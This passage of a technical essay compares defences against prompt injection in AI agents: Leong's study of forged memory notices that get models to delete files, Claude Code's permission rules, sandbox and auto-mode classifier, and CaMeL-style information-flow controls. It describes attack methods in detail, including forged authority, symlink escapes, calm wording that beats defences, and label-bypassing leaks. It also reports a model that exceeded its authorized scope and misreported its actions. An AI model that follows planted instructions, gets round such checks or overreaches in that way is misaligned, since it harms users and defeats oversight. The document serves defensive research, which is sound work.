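Uppala's forbidden requests came from the user. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested commands planted in an agent's memory. The agent managed files and had a tool for deleting them. One memory record told it to preserve a project directory. An attacker had added another, claiming official authority and ordering a cleanup. In the main experiments, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the agent to consult its memory and didn't prohibit deletion, so the model had to decide which record to follow.

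GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each called the deletion tool in all 150 trials when given one fixed notice that claimed forged authority and named the protected directory. Without the forged authority, they called it in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials, respectively. Leong then tried 50 differently worded notices on 29 models, which gave 14,294 valid trials.

The result of that larger experiment depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Leong decided in advance to count a deletion only if the call named the protected directory, and the average rate under that rule was 1.21%. But none of the 50 notices named a directory, and models often chose the folder that contained the protected one. Counting those calls raises the average to 12.9%, and counting every deletion call raises it to 20.2%. The 12.9% figure seems the most useful, because deleting a folder normally deletes its contents.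 However, Leong chose that rule after seeing the data, and the deletions were simulated. Without a forged notice, all three rates were below 1%.

Leong published the study in August 2026 and substantially corrected it in October. The August version reported that GPT-4.1-mini deleted the files in 99.3% of trials even though it recognised the forged authority in 98.7%. The recognition figure came from a keyword search that had matched phrases such as "no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim". When Leong repeated the test with two other models judging the responses, they never agreed that GPT-4.1-mini had called the notice fake. In a new run, Leong asked ten models to examine the record first. They made 509 deletions and expressed doubt about the notice in only 25 of those cases.

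The corrected results are more favorable to prompts, at least in some cases. In the repeat of the original test, asking the model to examine the record first reduced deletions from 150 of 150 trials to none for GPT-5.5 and from 133 to none for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-4.1-mini still deleted every time. In the new run, GPT-4.1-mini deleted in 6 of 150 trials with one version of the instruction and in all 150 with a longer version that ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request, and a developer could easily write either version.

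Stricter standing instructions may also help. When Leong's system prompt gave 15 models read-only access and explicitly prohibited deletion, the models attempted deletions in 1.76% of trials, and GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of the 132 attempts. That test also used new notices and a different message format, so the result can't be attributed entirely to the stricter rule.

A model's resistance to one attack did not reliably predict its resistance to another. GPT-5.5 never obeyed a notice full of capital letters and claims of override authority, but it obeyed a calmly worded request to clear temporary files 84% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted three reworded attacks, but when a fourth placed the command third in a dull list of tasks, it followed the command in 69% of trials. Behavior under the same model name could also vary by backend. Under matching conditions, GPT-4.1 carried out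 the deletion in 16 of 74 trials on one backend and 1 of 126 on another.

Leong also built a check outside the model. It admits only memory records with a valid cryptographic signature, and it allows deletions only within the directory that a token covers. The client's software issues the token before calling the model and never shows it to the model. In 1,350 trials on a real directory tree, no file outside a token's scope was deleted. The check also rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, but it did so before any model ran, so the record trials show only that the code works.

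In the trials with a model, the check stopped all 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted directory. In 34 of them, the path led through a symbolic link, an entry inside the permitted directory that points somewhere else. A simpler check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34. The check therefore has to establish what the call will affect, rather than rely on whether its argument looks plausible.

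When a properly signed record contained a planted request to delete something inside the permitted directory, the deletion went ahead in 31 of 42 trials. As with call B, the token was valid and the target was within its limits, but nobody with authority wanted the action. The policy could not express the difference between a wanted deletion and an unwanted one.

### What the model can add

Only the model reads the whole task and can interpret it. If the employee types "refund order 1182 and add $50 for the trouble", a good model can look up the order, see the $40 payment and work out that $90 is the right amount. If the employee asks only for the refund, the same model can refund $40 and treat the ticket's demand for $90 as the customer's opinion. ScopeGate would allow a $90 refund in both cases with a $100 ceiling, and block it in both with a $40 ceiling.

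Developers can also train models to rank instructions by source. In the "instruction hierarchy" proposed by Wallace and colleagues, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank text in a tool result. The model learns to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. Surapani and colleagues accept that training reduces unauthorized proposals. Leong found that later releases from the same company tended to resist the forged notice better than earlier ones, though model names don't show what changed in training. In the shop, a model that reliably ranked its instructions would ignore a command in the ticket and so could stop both bad refunds without a list of accounts.

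Ranking instructions helps less when the attacker doesn't issue a command. A ticket might give a new account number for the refund. The employee wants the assistant to use facts from the ticket, so the model may see no conflict between instructions. It is also uncertain what models learn from this kind of training. Geng and colleagues, cited by Leong, found that claims of authority, expertise or consensus influenced models more than the formal ranking of developer over user. Li and colleagues found that models trained against injection pick up superficial cues such as position and trigger words. GPT-5.5 refused loud notices and obeyed calm ones, which is consistent with that finding.

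Some models still do very well. The Gemini 3.1 Pro preview scored zero in Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark. In one of Leong's tests, an automated attacker used 900 queries trying to find a notice that Claude Sonnet 5 would obey and failed. These results are useful, particularly to a company choosing between models, but a zero should be compared with the model's performance on legitimate work. In one of Leong's setups, the Gemini 3 Flash preview deleted nothing under attack, but it also carried out none of 50 authorized deletions, so it may have resisted the attack or may just not have used the tool.

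A low average success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each planted ticket had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who filed 100 of them would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the chances aren't independent. Leong found that on some models a given wording tended to work nearly every time or not at all, which helps an attacker who can test wordings in private before sending one.

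The user may not notice when an attack succeeds. *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark of 19 models, classified an average of 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of the job and completed the user's own task in 94.3% of attacked runs. An employee who asked for a refund and saw it go through would have little reason to check whether the agent had issued a second one.

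Models can exceed their authority without any attacker. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the company's head of safety systems said the model had done worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within its authorized scope and reporting its own actions. Ray (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model would go beyond the original request without asking for further directions.

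OpenAI deserves credit for testing for this and withholding the model. But the regression means that developers can't assume the next model will respect limits as well as the last one did, and if a framework relies on the model's judgement, switching models changes its access policy. ScopeGate's rules would stay the same, and would stop an overeager model from using an unlisted tool or paying an unlisted account. They would not stop a model from issuing a permitted refund before the employee had decided to give one.

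## Claude Code: approval by the user or by a second model in the client

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes the kind of check that the frameworks leave to developers. It usually runs on a programmer's own computer, where it can edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and call tools on MCP servers. To decide whether to carry out an action the model proposes, the client applies fixed rules, asks the user or asks a second model. Anthropic's documentation explains that instructions in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the client allows.

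### Rules and prompts

Users and employers can write allow, ask and deny rules. The client checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A rule that denies every command beginning with `aws`, Amazon's cloud tool, therefore blocks `aws s3 ls` even if an allow rule names exactly that command. This is blunt, but it stops a developer from using a narrow allow rule to undo an employer's broad ban.

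Rules for MCP tools are coarser, because in a settings file they can name a server or a tool but not the value of an argument. The shop could require approval for every refund but not only for those above $40. Such a rule is what Mellafe Zuvic calls a capability gate. For finer control, a developer can write a hook, a program that the client runs before a tool call and that can block the call. A hook could look up order 1182 in the payment system and stop both bad refunds, but the shop would have to write and maintain it, as it would a ScopeGate policy.

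Permission rules for shell commands match the command's text. The documentation warns that they match the form in which the model usually writes a command and aren't a security boundary around the program. Many restrictions that developers want also depend on something other than the command. For example, "never commit secrets" depends on the files' contents, which permission patterns don't inspect. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares Claude Code's built-in controls with the security instructions in CLAUDE.md files, which hold a project's standing instructions to the model. An automated classifier estimated that the controls covered 16.6% of those security instructions, a figure the paper considers too high.

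In Manual mode, the client asks the user about most actions that no rule already allows or blocks. The prompt for a shell command shows the command and a short description. The user can refuse, approve it once, or approve it and stop the client from asking about similar commands. The last choice saves an allow rule for later sessions in the same repository, even if the user only meant to finish one job. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure, so they aren't good evidence that the user wants the same answer next time.

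### The sandbox

Claude Code also has a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit the files and network addresses that shell commands can reach. By default, sandboxed commands can write to the project's directory and a temporary folder, and connecting to a new internet domain requires approval. The limits also apply to any program that a command starts, so they hold even if the client's assessment of the command is wrong. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send private files to an attacker, and without the file limit, it could tamper with the system to gain network access.

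Because the operating system limits the damage, the client can run most sandboxed commands without asking the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84%. The reduction may be smaller for projects that need wider access. The figure doesn't show how many of the removed prompts would have led the user to stop a harmful command.

The sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. MCP servers run outside it, according to Anthropic's documentation. The sandbox would not prevent a bad refund, because the money moves in the payment system, not on the employee's computer.

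Network limits can also be too coarse. Anthropic's Cowork, a related product for office work, has to contact Anthropic's service. An early version checked only the destination of that traffic, not whose account a request would use. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy on the user's machine that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. It put the proxy there because its servers couldn't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

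### A classifier in the user's place

In auto mode, a second model called the classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to approve calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that auto mode was the default for individual and team plans. Anthropic's current documentation lists it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

The client still applies the rules first, so a deny rule blocks the call and an ask rule brings up a prompt. It then lets through read-only actions and edits to most project files, which the user can review later. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and MCP calls. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives a reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the client goes back to asking the user.

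In many sessions, Anthropic's server now makes this check as part of the request that runs the main model. The decision point is then on the server, but the client remains the enforcement point and refuses the call if no verdict arrives.

The classifier treats the user's messages as the main source of authority. Under Anthropic's published rules, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which can overwrite shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. In one case, an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control over the account. The classifier blocked the call because the role didn't match the request. The cloud service would have had trouble detecting the mismatch because it didn't receive the user's request for read-only access.

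Relying on the user's messages fails when somebody else wrote them. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that included a request to send credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would reliably prevent this, since the request appeared to come from the user. It has since added a category of actions that the classifier should refuse even when the user asks for them, including sending private data outside.

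According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls. The client removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because planted instructions usually arrive there. Including the explanations and results also made the classifier worse at catching calls that exceeded the user's request.

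The classifier can't check where the agent got the values in a proposed action. Suppose the employee types "refund order 1182" and the agent proposes to send $90 to a stranger's account. The classifier can tell that the employee named neither the amount nor the account, but the same is true of a correct $40 refund for which the agent looked up both. The client has the ticket and could trace the stranger's account number to it, but it doesn't pass the ticket to the classifier. The documentation describes this filtering for checks that Claude Code itself sends, as opposed to those made on Anthropic's server.

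### How often the classifier is wrong

Most of the published error rates come from Anthropic. The exception below is a separate stress test summarized in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

| Calls tested | Number | Acceptable calls blocked | Unacceptable calls allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 0.4% | |
| Real calls that exceeded an employee's request | 52 | | 17% |
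| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | | 5.7% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic's changes | Not given | | 7% |
| Stress test with unclear or risky requests | 253 | 19.8% | 81.0% |

The 0.4% matters for convenience, because users would turn off a check that often blocked harmless work. The 17% matters more for authorization, but it is based on only about nine missed calls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. Surapani and colleagues identified the same difficulty in turning a plain-English task into something a program can check. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully.

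The stress test's result is far worse, partly because the test varied how clearly the user expressed the request and how much a mistake would affect. Its 81% is an end-to-end rate, so it may include project edits that never reach the classifier. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has changed the system since. Neither figure measures how often auto mode allows a harmful call in ordinary use, but together they suggest that auto mode is much weaker when the request is ambiguous.

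Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts, such as whether a repository is public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The client can now also look up whether a command would discard unsaved work. This works for Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, because Claude Code is built to query it, but Claude Code has no built-in way to find out what a customer paid for order 1182.

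Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also combines approvals, a sandbox and an automatic reviewer. Its sandbox is on in the default permissions mode, and OpenAI presents it as a way to reduce approval fatigue. Having the sandbox on by default seems better for shell commands than Claude Code's default, because it protects users who never open the settings. The reviewers are harder to compare. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% even with permission checks off, so auto mode had almost no room to lower it. Against Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with the reviewer on, which is better evidence that an automatic reviewer can help. OpenAI released a new version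 of its reviewer after the test.

### Annotations and hidden effects

A client has much less information about an MCP tool than about a Git command. The tool's name, description and argument schema come from the tool server. The server can also add annotations, which label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat with the same arguments, or connected to outside systems. A client could use these to skip the approval prompt for a tool that only reads data and to show a warning before running one that deletes data.

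The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This is because a server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway, as a March post from Model Context Protocol (2026) explains. When the maintainers were considering annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust.

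A false "read-only" label is more harmful than a false "destructive" one, because it can remove a prompt that the user needed, while a false "destructive" label only adds an unnecessary prompt. Claude Code uses the same reasoning for a separate marker, with which a server can indicate that a tool requires user interaction. The client then asks the user even in auto mode and even if an allow rule matches. It can do this without trusting the server, although a server that marked every tool would add to the user's fatigue.

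By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can change things, may be destructive and may contact outside systems. But many servers supply no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they follow these defaults. According to the March post, most clients also treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it. Installation is weak evidence that a remote server can be trusted, because its operator can change what a tool does after the user has approved it.

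Even an accurate annotation describes the tool rather than the individual call, so a refund tool has the same annotation for good and bad refunds. The maintainers are considering richer labels, including a proposal from GitHub and OpenAI to label data by its trustworthiness and sensitivity, but they say any guarantee has to come from an enforced control.

The client also can't observe what happens inside the upstream service. It has only the request it sent and the result the tool server returned. When the payment system issues a refund, it might also notify the customer, restock the item or cancel a delivery, and the client can't detect this unless the result mentions it. A refund caused by planted text would look like any other successful, authorized call in the log.

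### What an approval is worth

If users approve prompts without reading them, their clicks don't show meaningful consent. Anthropic's earlier engineering posts reported an approval rate of about 93%, and by August it was 97%. These high rates are weak evidence that users aren't reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and they worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose. People might be more careful with a production database, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The result is a serious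 problem for any design that relies on the user to catch bad tool calls.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

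Users have reasons not to read approval prompts closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that they must do their own jobs while supervising the agent and predicting the consequences of its actions. The prompts may not help them much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on files.

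The usual reply is that users would give meaningful consent again if they saw fewer and better prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that interrupts hundreds of times can be less safe than one that interrupts five times, because the reviewer stops reading. Claude Code's users do engage with some requests. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

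The tester experiment supports only half of the reply. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue matters. But they approved roughly five out of six even near the start, so reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. The remaining prompts would also have to give users better information.

There are sensible proposals for doing this, but little evidence yet on how well they work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests confirming the goal before work begins, asking only about riskier actions and making mistakes reversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user could undo an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who can change its details before it runs.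 In the shop, an employee could then correct $90 to $40 instead of just approving or refusing.

Some users supervise by interrupting the agent instead of approving each action. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. This works reasonably well for code edits, which users can reverse, but an employee who interrupts the agent after a refund has gone through is too late to stop it.

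The shop could keep auto mode for routine work and add an ask rule for the refund tool. An ordinary prompt would then show the employee a $90 refund and an account number. A better prompt would also show that the customer had paid $40 from a different account, but the client has that information only if the agent has looked it up. Under the current MCP revision, a tool server can request more input before it completes an action, so the refund server could return the order's details with a request for confirmation. The employee, who knows whether the shop owes this customer compensation, would then have the facts needed to decide. The client would have to rely on the server for accurate order details, and an employee who handles two hundred refunds a day might still stop reading the prompts.

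## CaMeL: permissions attached to data inside the client

Claude Code's classifier can't check where the values in a proposed call came from, but CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind, can. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the system. The client records each value's source and who may read that value, and ordinary software checks those records before each tool call.

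CaMeL builds on the "dual LLM" pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the pattern pairs a planning model, which can call tools but never sees untrusted text, with a quarantined model, which reads the emails and documents but can't call tools.

CaMeL's planning model writes a complete program, in a restricted version of Python, from the user's request and the tool descriptions. An interpreter in the client runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, it calls the quarantined model. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable and keeps the contents hidden from the planning model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the policies as Python functions.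 Each one receives the proposed call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". The policy is therefore the decision point and the interpreter is the enforcement point, and neither depends on a model's judgement.

### Sending Bob a document

In the CaMeL paper's main example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. A simplified program for this request might be:

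```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
name = quarantined_model("Find the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The interpreter labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers. Suppose the user, Bob and a colleague called Priya can all read the notes, but only the user and Bob can read the document.

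| Line | Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `notes` | The notes file | User, Bob, Priya |
| 2 | `address` | The notes file, through the quarantined model | User, Bob, Priya |
| 3 | `name` | The notes file, through the quarantined model | User, Bob, Priya |
| 4 | `document` | The document file, and the notes that supplied its name | User, Bob |

Before line 5 runs, the interpreter checks a policy that allows an attachment to be sent only to its permitted readers. If the notes contain Bob's real address, the email goes out.

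Suppose an attacker has edited the notes to give Bob's address as mallory@example.com. The quarantined model returns that address on line 2, and the program continues as before until line 5, where the interpreter refuses the call because Mallory isn't one of the document's readers. With the dual LLM pattern alone, the email would have gone to Mallory, because the attack changes only a value and not the sequence of tool calls. Debenedetti and colleagues identified this flaw and added the labels to fix it.

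The outcome depends on the policy. Willison describes a simpler rule, under which the recipient's address must be trusted and the user can approve an unknown one. Bob's real address also came from the notes, so that rule could interrupt the honest email as well as the attack. The rule about readers blocks the attack and allows the honest email, unless nobody has yet shared the document with Bob, which may be why he asked for it.

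### Hardy's remedy and the two refunds

CaMeL stands for "capabilities for machine learning". Its labels address the problem that Hardy found in Tymshare's compiler, which received a file name with no indication of whose authority should apply to it. In CaMeL, the name BILL would carry a label showing that it came from the user, and a policy could use that label to block the write to the billing file.

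However, CaMeL's capabilities are tags that a policy has to interpret. Hardy's design needed no such policy because its capabilities were references that gave the holder the right to use a file. CaMeL's client still holds a token that covers every call the user could make, so if a policy is too loose, the interpreter will let a harmful call through.

The labels are useful for the shop's refunds. If the employee types "refund order 1182", the planning model can write a program that looks up the order and returns the recorded payment to the recorded account. The program never takes a value from the ticket, so the planted text can't cause either bad refund.

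If the employee asks the assistant to settle the customer's complaint, the program may have to take an amount from the ticket. A policy could require the account to come from the payment system, and the amount to come from either the payment system or the employee. This policy would block the $90 refund to a stranger and the $90 that the ticket demanded, but allow $90 if the employee had typed that figure. ScopeGate has only a ceiling to go by, so it can't distinguish an amount the employee typed from the same amount in the ticket. If a customer had closed an old account, someone would still need to approve the new one.

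### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti had helped create. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026). The attacks arrive in the results of tool calls.

The revised CaMeL paper reports that the system solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two injections that were counted as successful. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker controlled, a case that CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text search wrongly flagged the quotation as a successful attack. *Indirect Prompt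 Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, the median task under CaMeL took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

Later tests found a much larger drop in completed tasks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies off and then on. Not all of the attacked runs finished, so the totals in the last column differ.

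| Model | Policies | Ordinary tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Garby and colleagues also cite a separate test on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, in which CaMeL solved 7 with its policies enabled. A deployed client could ask the user about a blocked call, which might recover some of the lost tasks.

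In the banking reruns, the policies reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and prevented only a handful of attacks. But AgentDojo probably understates how useful policies are. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file read that would never appear in the program for the user's task, so writing the program first defeats those attacks without any policy.

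An attacker who supplies false information instead of a command is harder to stop. For example, the body of an email can imitate the format of a second email from a trusted colleague, and a model may accept the forged sender as real. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of attack against leading agent defences. Planted commands succeeded in at most 0.7% of trials, while forged data succeeded in up to 50%.

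The benchmark is also becoming too easy for recent models. In a version that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for several cooperating agents, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against undefended GPT-4.1, but none of 949 succeeded against undefended GPT-5.5. They caution that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it. The main reason to use CaMeL with the strongest models is therefore its guarantee, since they have almost no room to improve on the benchmark.

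### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add new steps to the program. This property is called control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as confining the agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. In the GitHub demonstration, the user asked only about the open issues in a public repository. A program for that request would list and summarise the issues, and nothing in a planted issue could make the program read a private repository.

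The guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. If an employee pastes in a prompt that an attacker wrote, as happened in Anthropic's exercise, the planning model will build the attacker's instructions into the program. CaMeL also trusts tool descriptions, so a malicious tool server could use them to try to influence the program.

A fixed program can also give an attacker a lot of freedom. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs without policies, the planning model wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for each tool, and the file's text determined which tools it used. The attacker could therefore get the agent to do what the file asked without changing the program.

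Policies can limit the damage, but someone has to write and maintain them. Willison is nervous about any system that requires users to think about security policies, and says he has enough trouble with them himself after two decades in application security. The shop would have to decide which fields in its payment system can set the destination of a refund, and what to do when a customer's bank account has changed. If the client asks the employee about every exception, the employee will get the same fatigue that Claude Code's approval prompts cause. A CaMeL prompt could at least show that the address came from the meeting notes, which would help a careful user more than the address alone would.

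Even a good policy may not catch false content. An attacker who edits the meeting notes could change the name of the document and leave Bob's address alone. The policy would then allow the wrong file to be sent to Bob, as long as he had permission to read it.

False content can also determine which branch of a program runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to plan in advance for cookie banners, failed clicks and other surprises. Its programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without the defence. But a fake cookie banner in an advertisement could trigger a legitimate branch that clicked on the attacker's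 link. CaMeL's policies are little help here, because a call to click at certain coordinates looks the same whether it closes a banner or deletes a file.

### Secrets in the branch not taken

Labels can also miss information that leaks through the program's choices. In an example from Garby and colleagues, an attacker wants to know whether a bank balance is above a threshold. If the program sends an email only when the balance is high, CaMeL can block the email because the decision to send it depends on private data.

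A less direct program gets around this. It sets a public variable, `rich`, to true, then changes it to false if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that change, so CaMeL never marks `rich` as private. A later line can send an email if `rich` is true, and the email's arrival reveals that the balance is high.

Researchers found another leak in the way CaMeL retries a failed program. The retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels, and whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret. An attacker could repeat the process to extract the secret one bit at a time. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into fixed text made CaMeL treat the value as trusted. These bugs can be fixed, but they show that a guarantee about labels holds only where the software tracks them correctly.

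Garby and colleagues' alternative is a small programming language with machine-checked proofs about how information moves through it. The proofs cover secrets leaked by which branch a program takes, but don't rule out every leak from whether the program finishes.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A user may ask an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The planning model can't know which tools this requires until it reads the list, and CaMeL is designed to prevent it from reading untrusted text. The planning model can write a program with branches for outcomes it anticipates, but a to-do list may contain almost anything. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call such tasks data dependent.

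Even when the steps are predictable, a policy may forbid the agent from using what it reads. To pay an invoice, for example, the agent normally has to take the amount and account from a document that someone else wrote. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that can mark such a value as acceptable for a particular use. The planning model writes this exception, called an endorsement, into the program before outside text can influence it. With GPT-5.2, Randori succeeded in 36 of 48 banking runs with its label checks on, twice as many as CaMeL with policies.

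Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded across three models. In both, the user had asked it to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori blocked this attack without endorsements, but two of the models then solved fewer ordinary tasks. An endorsement records that the user is willing to rely on the file, but it can't establish that the file's contents are genuine.

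### FIDES and Progent

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which also labels data by how trustworthy it is and who may read it. Its planning model chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. The client hides a tool's result behind a variable name only if showing it would make the conversation less trusted or more private. The agent can therefore handle an untrusted GitHub issue without marking everything that follows as untrusted, which is an improvement over keeping a single running label for the conversation, as Microsoft and GitHub do with GitHub's server.

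FIDES can also restrict a quarantined model to a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. Planted text can influence which answer the model gives but can't add a new instruction, so a policy might allow the answer where it would block free text. This is sensible for sorting emails but riskier for deciding whether a customer deserves a refund, because a single false "yes" could cost the shop money.

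With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack that Costa and colleagues considered within scope. Under policy enforcement, it completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic agent when using GPT-4o, and 16% more when using OpenAI's o1. FIDES deliberately leaves some side channels open. An observer who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the private data that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because closing the channel would essentially mean blocking any publicly visible call after the agent had read something private.

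*Progent* (2025) takes a simpler approach, wrapping an agent's tools in a check on each call. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes Progent's policies as limits on which tools an agent may call and with which argument values. These policies resemble ScopeGate's, except that Progent can have a model write the policy for each request and update it as results arrive. A shop therefore doesn't have to write a new policy for every ticket, and the agent doesn't have to plan everything in advance.

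However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that text planted in a tool's result could lead Progent to loosen its restrictions when it updates them. ScopeGate avoids this by barring model output from its policy. Both systems check values without regard to their source.

### Checking the whole program first

CaMeL checks each call just before it runs, so it can detect a problem late. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL might spend a long time analysing an alert before detecting that the program contains no approval step.

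CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, examines every path through the program before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT reports the problem to the planning model, which can add the missing step. It can also enforce rules about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every ticket it opens. Some checks still have to wait until the program runs, because the program doesn't contain Bob's address or the list of people who may read the document. CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops to keep the analysis manageable.

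### Why the tool server needs the labels

Suppose two employees each ask the assistant for help with a complaint about order 1182. The first types $90 as the refund amount. The second leaves the amount to the assistant, which takes $90 from text planted in the ticket. In both cases, the refund server receives the same tool name, order number, account and amount, with an equally valid token, so no rule on the server can allow the first call and refuse the second. The interpreter can tell the calls apart because it recorded where the $90 came from.

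Surapani and colleagues describe an authorization decision as combining a record of who delegated authority to whom with a record of where the content behind a call came from. A token gives the server part of the delegation record, but the record of the content's origin stays in the client unless the client sends it.

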